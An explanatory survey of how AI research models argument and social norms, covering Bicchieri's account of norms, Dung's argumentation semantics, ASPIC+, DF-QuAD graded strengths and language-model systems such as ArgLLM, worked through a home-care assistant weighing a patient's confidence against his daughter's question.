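# Argument and Social Norms in AI Systems

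## What does it take to argue, and to know a social norm?

People use argument and social norms to settle what to believe and how to treat one another. To argue is to offer reasons for a claim. A social norm, such as waiting one's turn or keeping a friend's secret, is a standard of behaviour that members of a group expect of one another and enforce by approval and disapproval. Computer scientists have worked on both for more than three decades, mostly in the field of multi-agent systems, which studies programs that have to negotiate and cooperate with other programs or with people. The subject matters more in practice now because of language models, which learn from large amounts of text to produce text and underlie current AI assistants. People consult these assistants about illness and family quarrels, where a bad reason or a tactless answer does damage.

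According to *Agentifying Agentic AI* (Dignum and Dignum, 2025), "agentic" systems, meaning language models that act on a user's behalf, have adopted little from earlier multi-agent research. Its table of that field's main concepts lists argumentation as absent from these systems and norms as not modelled, and rates theory of mind (the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend) as very rudimentary. Dignum and Dignum write as advocates of the older tradition, and their table mostly records which explicit mechanisms a system contains, not how it behaves. A language model with no module for norms can still be tactful, since it has learned from the writing of tactful people. Dignum and Dignum object that nobody can verify such behaviour in advance or rely on it to happen again.

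### Arguments and what defeats them

In this research, an argument is a claim together with the premises someone offers as reasons for it. It doesn't have to involve a quarrel. For example, "The pharmacy's website lists its closing time as six, it is now five, so the pharmacy is open" is an argument with two premises and a conclusion.

One argument can attack another by counting against it, or support it by counting in its favour. For example, someone might argue that a pharmacy is open now because its usual hours, as listed on its website, include the current time. An attack can target the conclusion (a neighbour has just walked past and found the door locked), a premise (nobody has updated the website in years), or the step between them (today is a public holiday, when the usual hours do not apply). If someone at the pharmacy answers the phone, that supports the claim that it is open.

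The conclusion about the pharmacy is defeasible, which means that it holds until a good enough reason against it appears. In mathematical proof, by contrast, a conclusion that follows from a set of premises still follows when more premises are added, so new information never overturns a theorem. Someone reasoning defeasibly may have to give up a sensible conclusion when she learns something new, and she may get it back if she then learns that only the next region observes the holiday. Nearly all reasoning about conduct is defeasible. People ought to keep their appointments, but someone who misses one to drive a neighbour to hospital has done nothing wrong.

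Arguing with another person also involves commitment, because whoever asserts a claim must then defend or withdraw it. The philosopher Robert Brandom based an account of meaning on this practice, which he called the game of giving and asking for reasons. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), a paper on language models that draws on his account, stresses that commitments and entitlements are social achievements that exist only where people hold one another to account. An AI system can print premises and a conclusion without anyone holding it to them.

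Rational discourse is discussion in which people settle claims by giving reasons that anyone affected can challenge, rather than by rank or the power to end the conversation. Jürgen Habermas gave the best-known account of it, which sets conditions on who may take part and what they may question.

### What makes a norm social

People use the word "norm" for habits, table manners, moral commandments and statutes alike. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri separates these in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her 2006 book *The Grammar of Society*, by looking at what each rests on in the minds of those who follow it. Her definition of a social norm concerns a rule R, a population P and a type of situation S in which people's interests partly conflict although all could gain from cooperating. R is a social norm in P if a sufficiently large part of P consists of people who each

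- know that R exists and applies to situations of type S, and
- prefer to follow R in such situations on condition that they believe (a) that enough others follow it and (b) that enough others expect them to follow it. For some people (b) is sufficient only if those others also want them to conform and may reward or punish them.

Bicchieri calls belief (a) an empirical expectation, which is about what others do, and belief (b) a normative expectation, which is about what others think one ought to do. The words "on condition that" are important in the definition because someone who follows a social norm would stop wanting to if she came to think that nobody else followed it, or that nobody thought she ought to.

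The prisoner's dilemma shows what the condition does. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. A selfish player most prefers defecting while the other cooperates, then joint cooperation, then joint defection, and finally cooperating alone. Defecting is therefore the better choice whatever the other does, so both players defect and get their third-best outcome. For people who follow a norm of cooperation, and whose two expectations are met, Bicchieri gives a different ranking: joint cooperation, joint defection, defecting alone, cooperating alone. The best reply to cooperation is now cooperation, while the best reply to defection is still defection, so the group has two stable states. The state it reaches depends on what its members expect of one another, so a norm can collapse even if no one has changed their mind about its merits.

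So a norm can also exist where nobody visibly obeys it. Bicchieri's example comes from the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's study of the Ik, hunter-gatherers close to starvation. The Ik repaired leaking roofs at night so that nobody would offer help they would have to repay, and hunted alone and furtively to avoid anyone with a claim to a share. They did this because norms of reciprocity were in force. An observer who only counted acts of sharing would have concluded that no such norms existed. Prohibitions pose a similar problem, because people who obey a norm against staring at strangers do nothing that an observer would notice.

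Conventions, like social norms, rest on expectations, but with conventions people's interests align. In *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, Bicchieri (2014) gives the example of greetings. Whether strangers bow or shake hands hardly matters as long as they do the same thing, and someone who gets it wrong mostly harms himself, so others have little reason to punish him. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) similarly distinguishes mere conventions from social norms by the absence of expected sanctions, where a sanction is any cost that a group imposes for a violation, from silence to exclusion.

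Unlike allegiance to a social norm, allegiance to a moral principle does not depend on what others do. Bicchieri tests this by the excuses people accept. "I did not pay my dues because nobody pays" is a reasonable excuse for breaking a social norm, but few would accept from a soldier that he killed prisoners because the rest of his unit did. She does not think the boundary is sharp, and in the earlier chapter she grants that even deep moral commitments have given way in concentration camps. In her view, people's attitude toward a rule makes it social or moral, so the same rule can be a social norm for one member of a family and a moral principle for another.

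Laws are easier to tell apart from social norms. A state sets laws explicitly, specifies who must follow them, and attaches formal penalties. Social norms are often unspoken, people usually can't say when they began, and the penalties for breaking them range from gossip to ostracism.

Scholars disagree about how much social norms depend on sanctions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* describes norms as group rules that typically show up in regular behaviour maintained by social sanctions. Bicchieri holds that a group may have a social norm without enforcing it. She argues that some people comply out of fear, some to please others, and some because they find the expectation reasonable, and that sanctions have no weight for this last group. This group matters most for the link between norms and argument. If I accept that your expectation of me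 is reasonable but still want to act against it, I owe you (or at least myself) a justification that gives other reasons and explains why they outweigh yours. Bicchieri also describes learned norms as "default rules", which people apply to familiar situations without much thought and abandon when following them becomes too burdensome. In the vocabulary of argument, social norms are defeasible. For example, a norm of returning favours may lapse if the favour was a bribe.

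### A daughter's question

Suppose an AI assistant helps look after an elderly man at home. He has told it that he has stopped taking one of his heart medicines and wants this kept private. His daughter calls and asks the assistant how he is.

Every kind of rule from the previous pages applies to the answer. By convention, the reply to "How is he?" is often short and cheerful. A social norm of confidence requires people who help in a household to keep its secrets, and a norm of care requires them to speak up when someone is in danger. Many people would add a moral principle against lying. Health privacy law, which varies by country, may also apply. "He's doing fine" follows the convention and keeps the secret, but it misleads the daughter.

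The assistant also has to work out what each of them knows and wants. The daughter may be making conversation, or she may have noticed on her last visit that the pill box was full. If she assumes the assistant would warn her of anything serious, even a vague answer will reassure her more than it should. Her father may have stopped because the tablets made him dizzy, or because he misunderstood the doctor. Perhaps he only wants to spare her the worry. It is unclear whether he meant his request to cover his doctor too. If the assistant normally chats about his health, the daughter can infer nearly everything from a refusal such as "I can't discuss his medicines."

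The argument for not telling his daughter is that he asked for privacy and is capable of deciding about his own treatment. The argument for telling her is that stopping some heart medicines abruptly is dangerous and she could persuade him to get help. The two conclusions conflict, so each argument attacks the other. Evidence that he was confused when he made the request would attack the premise that he is capable of deciding, while a clear explanation of his reasons would support it. The argument for telling her can also be attacked at the step from danger to disclosure, since the assistant could press him to call his doctor or pharmacist today without involving her.

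One defensible answer is for the assistant to tell her that he should speak for himself about his health, offer to pass on that she called, and then urge him to talk to his doctor and to her. The assistant could explain its reasons to both of them. It can tell him that it kept his confidence and thinks he is running a risk. If she later learns the truth and feels deceived, it can tell her that it said nothing false and would have protected a confidence of hers in the same way. She could still challenge that and might have a good case. The answer is also defeasible. If he complains of chest pain tonight, the balance of reasons changes, and the assistant should call for help.

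### Two senses of normative competence

Researchers have begun to use the term "normative competence" for what such an assistant would need, but they mean two different abilities by it.

In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar defines the competence required as the ability to recognise, understand and act on reasons. He includes reasons for belief as well as reasons for action, so the definition covers arguing as much as behaving. He also includes noticing when a rule lacks authority or when a stronger reason defeats it. Lazar distinguishes analytical competence, which is knowing what the reasons favour, from practical competence, which is being disposed to do it. A person can have either without the other, and Lazar says his group has so far worked mostly on the analytical side.

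Related papers use similar ideas. *Artificial Persons* (2026) describes a capacity to form judgments and constrain actions in light of a wide range of moral norms. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) distinguishes moral performance, producing acceptable outputs, from moral competence, producing them for appropriate reasons. An assistant that keeps the father's secret only because its makers forbade all talk of medicines has performed well so far, but it lacks moral competence, and the same rule would keep it silent with the paramedics.

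*Building AI for the Democratic Matrix* (Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, defines normative competence differently, as the ability to detect social sanctions, attribute them to particular behaviour and adjust later actions to fit. The idea builds on Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast's model of social order, in which a group holds together because its ordinary members punish the same things. In the paper's formal version, an agent does not know which behaviour counts as punishable in its surroundings, or how people respond to violations. It is ε-competent if, across a range of possible surroundings, it performs within ε of an agent that knew both from the start, counting the sanctions it incurs as losses. If the agent can discover a rule only by breaking it and being sanctioned, ε cannot fall to zero.

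*NormGym* (2026) tests this ability. A language model or a person controls a newcomer, who moves through simulated places such as a café among five to nine other scripted agents. When one of these agents is sanctioned, a red X marks it for one time step. The newcomer never sees the rule itself, which may depend on an agent's social group, shown by its shirt colour.

Bicchieri distinguishes acknowledging that people in fact punish violations from recognising the punishment as legitimate, and the two abilities differ on this point. Hadfield's ability, as defined, requires only the acknowledgement. In Bicchieri's own example, where honour killing is a norm, a family that refuses to kill a daughter faces ridicule and exclusion. A system with only Hadfield's competence would identify those sanctions correctly and adjust to them. Hadfield and her co-authors do ask for more than avoiding punishment.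 They distinguish competence from compliance, which is keeping to the community's rules even where a violation would probably go unpunished, and they borrow Adam Smith's impartial spectator, who cares whether conduct deserves blame and not just whether it attracts any. But their spectator still judges by the community's standards, so this does not help much if the standards are the problem.

The reverse case is a system that reasons well but fails to notice the norms around it. A newcomer to the simulated café could not work out where people in its colour of shirt may sit just by reflecting on fairness. Lazar's definition seems to cover this case, because a norm in force is itself a reason, and an agent that recognised every reason would recognise that one. In practice, however, researchers mostly test moral reasoning on short written cases, and Lazar remarks that whoever reduces a real situation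 to fewer than 500 words has already done almost all the work of moral sensitivity. A high score on such cases therefore does not show whether the system would have noticed the relevant facts unaided.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) calls for agents that can both find norms and reason about them. To find norms, it suggests looking for collective behaviour that individual desires do not explain. To reason about them, it suggests using computational models of what people could agree to. The home-care assistant could use both abilities. If the daughter's voice goes cold after an evasive answer, the assistant should treat this as a sanction and infer that she expected to hear more. Her tone is weak evidence, though, on the separate question of whether she was entitled to hear more.

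## How can a program work out which arguments stand?

Whether the daughter is entitled to hear about her father's medicine depends on how the arguments on both sides fare against one another. They have to be considered together, because an argument that defeats one counterargument may lose to another. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, defined exactly which arguments stand in such a conflict. ("Nonmonotonic" here means much the same as "defeasible".) His definition puts an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best", into simple mathematical form, and most later work on the problem builds on it.

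Dung leaves out the content of the arguments altogether. In his argumentation frameworks each argument is a point in a graph and each attack is an arrow from one point to another. A program that evaluates the graph has nothing else to go on. Take four arguments about the daughter's call:

- A: tell her, because she can help.
- B: do not tell her, because he asked for confidence.
- C: the promise does not bind if he is in danger, and stopping a heart medicine is dangerous.
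- D: his doctor says the pause is safe.

B attacks A, C attacks B, and D attacks C. A does not attack B in return, on the assumption that a request for confidence normally outweighs a chance to help. Nothing attacks D, so D stands and C falls. C was the only objection to B, so B stands, A falls, and the assistant should keep the secret. Without D, which mentions neither the daughter nor the promise, C would stand, B would fall, A would stand, and the assistant should reveal the secret.

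### Sets of arguments that hold together

For any graph, Dung defines which sets of arguments a reasonable person could accept together. He calls such a set an extension, and researchers call a rule for picking out extensions a semantics. The notation x → y means "x attacks y", and S stands for a set of arguments from the graph.

- S is conflict-free if no member attacks another member or itself: there are no x and y in S with x → y.
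- S defends x if it hits back at everything that attacks x: for every y with y → x, there is a z in S with z → y.
- S is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- S is a preferred extension if it is admissible and as large as possible: no admissible set contains all of S and something more.
- S is a stable extension if it is conflict-free and attacks everything outside it: for every y not in S, there is an x in S with x → y.
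- S is the grounded extension if it is the smallest set that contains exactly the arguments it defends. In symbols, with Def(S) = {x : S defends x}, it is the smallest S for which S = Def(S).

In the example, {A, D} is conflict-free but not admissible, because B attacks A and neither A nor D attacks B. The set {B, D} is admissible, preferred, stable and grounded.

A program can find the grounded extension without searching through sets. Prakken (2025), in *Computational Argumentation*, a course reader from Utrecht University, gives the method as repeated use of Def, starting from the empty set. In words:

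1. Accept every argument that nothing attacks.
2. Reject every argument that an accepted argument attacks.
3. Accept every argument whose attackers you have all rejected.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a round adds nothing.

For the four arguments, the first round gives {D}. The second gives {B, D}, because D attacks C, which is B's only attacker. The third adds nothing, so the procedure stops. If the user deletes D, the rounds give {C} and then {A, C}. The procedure never removes an argument it has accepted, because a set still defends the same arguments after others are added to it.

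Dung also proved that if no chain of attacks goes on forever (for a finite graph, if no path of arrows leads back to its start), the grounded extension is the only preferred extension and the only stable one. The choice between semantics therefore makes no difference to the chain from D to A, but it can matter when arguments attack in circles.

### Ties and circles

If A and B are the only arguments, and neither a confidence nor a chance to help has priority, A and B attack each other. Since both arguments have an attacker, the procedure stops at once and the grounded extension is empty. But {A} and {B} are each admissible, because each argument attacks its attacker. Neither set can be enlarged without creating a conflict, so both are preferred extensions, and in this case also stable ones. Dung describes the grounded extension as the view of a sceptical reasoner and the preferred extensions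 as credulous. An argument is credulously accepted under a given semantics if at least one extension contains it, and sceptically accepted if all of them do. Under the preferred semantics, A and B are therefore credulously but not sceptically accepted.

An empty grounded extension correctly shows a tie, but it is little help to an assistant that has to answer the daughter on the phone. If the assistant leaves the medicine out of its answer, it has in effect acted on B.

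The two semantics can also disagree about an argument that is not part of a tie. Suppose the father gives two incompatible accounts of why he stopped taking his tablets. At breakfast he says they made him dizzy (E), and at lunch he says he misread the label (F). Each account attacks the other, and both attack the argument that he need not ring his doctor because the doctor told him to stop (G). G in turn attacks the argument that he should ring today (H). The preferred extensions are {E, H} and {F, H}. H belongs to both, so it is sceptically accepted under the preferred semantics. The grounded extension is empty because all four arguments have attackers, so it leaves H undecided. Most people would tell him to ring. But accepting H for this reason assumes that one of his accounts is true, and since he contradicted himself within a few hours, both may be false.

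A different weakness of the stable semantics is that a graph may have no stable extension. The simplest case is a single argument that attacks itself. The set containing it is not conflict-free, and the empty set does not attack it. In Dung's more lifelike example, about matchmaking, every possible couple is an argument, and one couple attacks another if they share a person who would rather be in the first. A man and a woman love each other, while three other people are in a love triangle in which the first loves the second, the second loves the third, and the third loves the first. The pairing of the man and woman forms the only preferred extension. No stable extension exists, because whichever two people from the triangle pair off, one of them would rather be with the third, who would accept. Many researchers at the time thought that a knowledge base without a stable solution must contain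 a mistake. Dung replied that love triangles exist in the world, so an accurate description of the world will sometimes have no stable solution.

### Where the arrows come from

Someone still has to specify which arguments attack which. In the first example this was done by hand, including the assumption that B attacks A and not the reverse. ASPIC+, which grew out of a European research project that ran from 2004 to 2007, derives the attacks from the internal structure of the arguments. The tutorial *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation* describes it as a framework for specifying systems, not a system itself, so the user supplies the content.

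The user enters premises and marks each as either an axiom, which nobody may attack, or an ordinary premise. She also enters strict and defeasible rules. The conditions of a strict rule guarantee its conclusion (if he is in Holland Park, he is in London), while those of a defeasible rule only create a presumption in its favour. The program then builds arguments by chaining rules. Each premise is already a small argument, and when the program has arguments for all of a rule's conditions, it can apply the rule to form a larger argument that contains them as sub-arguments.

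With "⇒" for a defeasible rule, the home-care case might look like this:

- r1: he asked for confidence ⇒ do not tell her
- r2: she can help ⇒ tell her
- r3: he has stopped his heart medicine ⇒ he is in danger
- r4: he is in danger ⇒ r1 does not apply
- r5: his doctor says the pause is safe ⇒ he is not in danger

A uses r2, B uses r1, C chains r3 and r4, and D uses r5. ASPIC+ has names for the three ways of attacking the argument about the pharmacy. An undermining attack contradicts an ordinary premise. For example, a recording in which the father asks for privacy about his money, not his medicine, would undermine B. A rebutting attack contradicts the conclusion of a defeasible rule. A and B rebut each other, and D rebuts C at its intermediate step, "he is in danger". An undercutting attack concludes that a defeasible rule does not apply, which is how C attacks B. C only removes the father's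 request as a reason for silence, and does not by itself imply that the assistant should tell the daughter.

The user also supplies a preference ordering of the arguments. A rebutting or undermining attack fails if the part it targets is strictly preferred to the attacker, but an undercutting attack succeeds regardless of the ordering. The program represents the successful attacks, called defeats, as arrows in a graph and evaluates the graph using Dung's definitions.

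Two of the three arrows in the original chain depend on preferences. B defeats A without being defeated in return only if the user ranks confidence above helpfulness. D defeats C without being defeated in return only if she ranks the doctor's word above the general rule that stopping heart medicine is dangerous. Without the second ranking, D and the claim of danger defeat each other. Grounded semantics then leaves all four arguments undecided, while preferred semantics returns one position with B and D and another with A and C. The user's rankings therefore determined much of the assistant's answer before the program started.

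*A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) applies ASPIC+ to moral choices, where such orderings are in dispute. Value-based frameworks, which are relevant to conflicts between norms, derive the ordering from the values that the arguments promote.

Usually the user ranks only rules and premises, and needs a method for turning these into a ranking of whole arguments. The ASPIC+ tutorial gives an example in which two reasonable methods produce opposite results. A professor snores in a university library. Snoring is misbehaviour (rule 1), people who misbehave lose access (rule 2), and professors keep access (rule 3). Rule 2 ranks above rule 3, which ranks above rule 1. It is less certain that he snored than that he is a professor. The last-link method compares only the final defeasible rule of each argument, here rules 2 and 3, so the professor loses access.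 The weakest-link method compares all the uncertain parts, so the argument against him loses because it relies on the less certain premise and the weakest rule.

Some researchers prefer the last-link result here because the real conflict is between two rules about access. When a chain of the same shape is about facts, their intuition favours the weakest-link result. Suppose a man was born in Scotland, so he is presumably Scottish, and Scots presumably like whisky, but he loves fitness and so presumably doesn't. Doubt about whether he is Scottish should weaken the conclusion that he likes whisky. Choosing a method is harder for the home-care assistant because its arguments mix facts and norms. An argument for warning the daughter might use a factual step from the missed tablets to danger, then a norm that danger creates a duty to warn. The last-link method would ignore how doubtful the danger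 is, while the weakest-link method could let a modest doubt about it cancel a serious duty.

### Three relatives and two seats

ASPIC+ does not allow an attack on the conclusion of a strict rule, so anyone who rejects that conclusion has to attack something earlier in the argument. People don't naturally argue this way, but the ban keeps the program from accepting claims that can't all be true. Suppose three relatives each want to go with the father to the clinic, and the car has two free seats. Each has a defeasible argument that he or she is coming, and by a strict rule, if two of them come, the third does not. If the third relative could answer "the other two are coming, so you aren't" by repeating "I am coming", each of the three arguments would defend itself. The set of all three would then be admissible, and under preferred semantics the program would accept that all three are coming.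 With the ban, the third relative has to attack one of the other two claims to a seat, and each preferred extension has only two relatives coming.

*ABDA-NL* (2026), a tool for exploring arguments in ordinary language, nevertheless permits the forbidden attack by using a variant called ASPIC−. The paper defends this choice by citing an empirical study that found this kind of rebuttal closer to how people evaluate arguments. The tool evaluates its graphs under grounded semantics, which leaves the relatives' claims undecided. This avoids overfilling the car, but it also gives nobody a seat. *Satisfying Rationality Postulates of Structured Argumentation Through Deductive Support* (2026) claims the first ASPIC-style system that avoids the drawbacks of the ban and still meets five standard requirements of soundness and coherence under preferred semantics. So it may be possible to allow natural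 arguments and still get consistent results, though the graph becomes more complicated.

### Strength by degrees

So far, an argument has been either in an extension or out of it. Many people would instead say that the case for telling the daughter is a bit stronger than the case against. Graded (or gradual) semantics give each argument a strength between 0 and 1. They usually work on graphs that contain supports as well as attacks, and start from a base score for each argument, which is its strength before the rest of the graph affects it.

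DF-QuAD, one of the most popular of these methods, comes from Rago, Toni and colleagues (2016), in *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates*. They designed it to help people compare options in open-ended decisions. An earlier algorithm for the same purpose could produce discontinuities, where a tiny change in one score makes the result jump. DF-QuAD has two steps, which *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) sets out compactly. First it combines the strengths x₁, …, xₖ of an argument's attackers into a single force:

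v⁻ = 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) … (1 − xₖ), or 0 if there are no attackers.

It combines the supporters into v⁺ in the same way. Then, if τ is the base score, the final strength σ is

- τ + (1 − τ)(v⁺ − v⁻) if support is stronger,
- τ − τ(v⁻ − v⁺) if attack is stronger,
- τ if they are equal.

A surplus of support moves the argument part of the way from its base score to 1, and a surplus of attack moves it towards 0. Suppose "tell the daughter" has a base score of 0.5, an attacker of strength 0.6 (he asked for confidentiality) and a supporter of strength 0.7 (she has persuaded him to see a doctor before). Support exceeds attack by 0.1, so the final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. If someone adds a second attacker of strength 0.5, the combined attack becomes 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Attack now exceeds support by 0.1, so the strength drops to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45.

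In a larger graph, the program starts with the arguments that nothing attacks or supports, then follows the arrows to the rest. The strength of each starting argument is its base score. The table shows the results for the original chain if every base score is 0.5.

| Argument | Grounded, with D | DF-QuAD, with D | Grounded, without D | DF-QuAD, without D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: tell her | out | 0.3125 | in | 0.375 |
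| B: do not tell her | in | 0.375 | out | 0.25 |
| C: the promise lapses | out | 0.25 | in | 0.5 |
| D: the pause is safe | in | 0.5 | – | – |

Both methods rank B above A when D is present and A above B when it is absent. But with D in the graph, their DF-QuAD scores differ by only 0.0625, because the effect of an argument fades with each step. If all base scores are 1, the effect does not fade, and the formulas give exactly 1 for the accepted arguments and 0 for the others.

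The original DF-QuAD algorithm works only on graphs without cycles. Rago, Čyras and Toni, in *Adapting the DF-QuAD Algorithm to Bipolar Argumentation*, extend it to any graph by fixing every base score at 0.5 and solving for all the strengths at once. They show that a solution exists and conjecture that it is unique. If A and B attack each other, the equations are a = 0.5 − 0.5b and b = 0.5 − 0.5a, so both arguments have a strength of one third and the tie remains.

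The numbers can look more objective than they are. In a chapter on online debates in the Journal of Applied Logics (2025), Antonis Bikakis and colleagues note that a base score may reflect an expert's assessment, an argument's popularity, or something else. These are very different quantities to put into the same formula. Prakken urges modellers to state which aspect of an argument's strength they mean.

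The formulas also contain judgements about how objections add up. Under DF-QuAD, ten attackers of strength 0.2 combine into a force of about 0.89, more than a single attacker of strength 0.8. That seems right if the ten doubts are independent, but wrong if ten people have posted the same doubt in different words. *Impact Measures for Gradual Argumentation Semantics* (2024) compares methods that favour the number of attackers with methods that favour their quality. Under DF-QuAD, one attacker of full strength also produces the maximum force of attack, so further objections change nothing. As *Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026) notes, DF-QuAD lacks strict monotonicity (roughly, that stronger opposition must always lower the result), while the rival quadratic energy model has it.

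Different methods can give very different results. If an argument has a base score of 0.99 and one attacker of strength 0.95, DF-QuAD gives it a strength of 0.99 × 0.05, or about 0.05. Another method, the Euler-based semantics, would keep it near 0.99. *From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation* (2026) found that under this method, arguments with base scores close to 0 or 1 hardly change in strength, whatever attacks or supports them. A user who is nearly certain of a claim and then hears a nearly conclusive objection would get opposite advice from the two methods.

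### Choosing a method and trusting the answer

One way to choose a semantics, which Bikakis and colleagues recommend, is to list the properties an application needs and pick a semantics that has them, since a property that one application requires may be irrelevant or even harmful in another. For the home-care assistant, caution about disclosure might favour the grounded semantics, and the need to say something on the phone might favour the preferred semantics.

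Another way is to ask which semantics best matches human judgement. Dietz, Kakas and Michael (2021), in *Computational Argumentation and Cognition*, summarise experiments that Marcos Cramer presented. The results favoured one family of semantics as a predictor of how people evaluate arguments, but could not clearly separate its members, and how people handle graphs with several acceptable sets remained open. A clear result would be useful for a program that has to explain itself to people, but it would show only how they reason, not whether they reason correctly.

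The grounded extension is quick to compute, because each round either accepts a new argument or ends the procedure. Preferred extensions can take much longer to list, because even a small graph can have a very large number of them. For example, twenty separate pairs of arguments that attack each other have 2²⁰ preferred extensions, more than a million, because either argument in each pair can be accepted. A program doesn't have to list them all to answer a question about one argument, but deciding whether at least one preferred extension contains a given argument is NP-complete. Every known method for doing this can, in the worst case, take time that grows exponentially with the size of the graph. Deciding whether all preferred extensions contain the argument is thought to be harder still.

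Researchers have written specialised programs, called solvers, for these tasks. *Computational Argumentation-based Chatbots* (Castagna, Kökciyan and colleagues, 2024) names nine of them. Any of the nine could easily handle a family's arguments about one phone call. The worst cases are a concern for graphs built from thousands of comments in an online debate.

The more serious limitation is that the answer is only as good as the arguments someone has entered. Dung opens his paper with two people whose countries are at war and who blame each other for the lack of negotiations. The first complains that the second's government does not recognise his, and the second replies that the reverse is also true. The first then calls the second's government terrorist. The exchange stops there, so the first speaker wins in Dung's framework. He would also win if the accusation were false, because an argument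 that nothing attacks is always accepted. Prakken notes that these semantics deal with whether one is justified in accepting a claim, not whether it is true.

The graph at least makes the answer easy to challenge. A daughter who disagrees with the assistant can see that the answer depends entirely on D, and she may know that the doctor gave his opinion before the latest test results came in. If she adds that as an attack on D, the assistant has to tell her. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (2024) describes a system that takes its arguments from a language model. It also proves that graded strengths under DF-QuAD respond to such challenges in the right direction: raising the base score of an argument on a claim's side never weakens the claim, and adding an argument against it never strengthens it.

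These guarantees apply only to arguments that someone thinks of. If nobody enters the doctor's opinion, nothing in the graph shows that it is missing, and the program concludes from A, B and C that the assistant should break the father's confidence.

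## What changes when a language model supplies the arguments?

For most of the field's history, a person had to think of every argument, rule and ranking, including the doctor's opinion, and type it in. Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026), in *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, consider this manual input a major limit on the practical use of argumentation programs. A family won't write out five rules before answering the phone, but a language model can read the father's messages and the doctor's letter and propose arguments within seconds.

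Vasileiou and colleagues want a language model to produce the arguments and the attacks and supports between them, and a solver of the kind described above to decide which arguments stand. The solver is deterministic, so the same graph always gives the same result. They also want each argument to include a pointer to its source passage, and they want the solver to recompute the whole graph whenever a user changes something. In their example, a system recommends a medicine because the patient's symptoms match a condition and the medicine treats that condition. A physician adds that this patient has a contraindication. The new argument attacks the second reason and may reverse the recommendation.

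A model can extract arguments from existing text, which researchers call argument mining. If the doctor's letter reads "We paused the tablets because his pulse was too slow", a mining program should pick out the slow pulse as a premise and the pause as the claim it supports. Older programs needed training for each task, while current models can often manage with a few examples in the prompt. A model can also generate arguments from what it learned in training. Either way, errors can build up. Vasileiou and colleagues cite a study in which models did well on single steps of preparing an argumentative essay but worse when they had to perform the steps in sequence.

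### From a claim to a verdict

*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* introduces ArgLLM, the best-known system that generates its own arguments. ArgLLM works in four steps.

1. Generate. The model writes one short argument for a claim and one against it, or "N/A" if it has no convincing one to offer. In a deeper version it then writes an argument for and against each of these, which makes seven arguments including the claim.
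2. Score. A second prompt asks the same model how likely each argument is to be valid, from 0 to 100 per cent. The answers become the base scores. The claim itself gets either a neutral 0.5 or a rating from the model.
3. Compute. The DF-QuAD formulas turn the base scores into a final strength for the claim.
4. Decide. If the strength is above 0.5 the verdict is "true", and otherwise "false".

Suppose ArgLLM produces the graph from the earlier DF-QuAD example, in which "tell the daughter" starts at 0.5 and ends at 0.55. The father objects to the supporting argument because she persuaded him to see a doctor only once, years ago, about a cough. He lowers its score from 0.7 to 0.5, so the attack, at 0.6, is now stronger. The claim's score drops to 0.45, which reverses the verdict.

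This is contestability, which means that a person can change a decision by challenging the reasons for it. If the father had typed the same objection into an ordinary chatbot, it might have changed its answer, kept it, or apologised and repeated it. With the graph, he knows before he changes the score which direction the result can move. The ArgLLM paper reports a similar case from its tests, in which the model Mixtral wrongly labelled a claim false because of an attacking argument that it scored at 0.9. The argument contained a fallacy, and lowering its score to 0.5 produced the correct verdict.

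### Does the graph make the answers better?

The ArgLLM paper tested the method on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. One set targets common misconceptions, another needs several steps of reasoning, and the third comes from medical exams. The main comparison was with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The paper concludes that the two perform comparably, which is slightly generous to ArgLLM. Across 22 pairings of a model with a dataset, the version with one argument on each side and a claim rated by the model beat chain of thought in four, tied in one and lost in 17, usually by a few percentage points. GPT-4o, the strongest model in the test, got 83% of the medical claims right with ArgLLM and 85% with chain of thought.

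When the claim started at a neutral 0.5 instead of the model's own rating, GPT-4o's accuracy with ArgLLM fell nine points, to 74%. Those nine points therefore came from a rating that the model supplies without reasons.

In ArgLLM, one model both writes the arguments and scores them, so the same misconception can affect both steps. *MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses several models to reduce this risk. Three small open models each write up to three arguments about a claim, and a program merges the results into one tree. A fourth model, GPT-4o mini, then scores every argument for relevance, factuality and ambiguity. In the paper's worked example, it gave two dubious arguments scores of only 0.05, so they had little effect.

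With the claim's rating fixed at 0.5, shallow MArgE trees were right on 71.5%, 69.5% and 58.0% of the same three kinds of claim, compared with 72.4%, 64.2% and 57.0% for a majority vote of the three small models. When GPT-4o mini also rated the claim, the best versions scored 83.7%, 80.4% and 73.3%. GPT-4o mini alone scored 80.2%, 79.4% and 76.0%, so the added arguments raised accuracy slightly on two datasets and lowered it on the medical one. Rating the claim added 13.3 points on average across all settings. A second layer of arguments changed accuracy by about one point, up or down.

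MArgE has a clearer advantage over free debate, in which two models argue and a third judges. The result of a debate depended heavily on which model had which role. When Llama and Phi debated the misconceptions, the judge was right 84.2% of the time if Llama defended the correct answer and 59.4% if Phi did. MArgE, which assigns no sides, was right about 82% of the time with the same pair.

Another remedy for a model's faulty memory is to give it documents. In ordinary retrieval-augmented generation, a search step finds relevant texts and the model reads them before it answers. *ArgRAG* (Zhu, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) instead builds a graph from the retrieved documents and computes the verdict with a graded semantics. The paper reports strong accuracy on two fact-checking benchmarks, PubHealth and RAGuard, but the method did much worse in a later comparison on other data.

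### One correction for every case

When the father lowers a score, he changes only that one answer. If his daughter calls again next week, the system may generate the same poor argument with the same high score. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) calls this local contestability. The paper's system, ArgEval, aims for global contestability, where a correction made in one case carries over to others.

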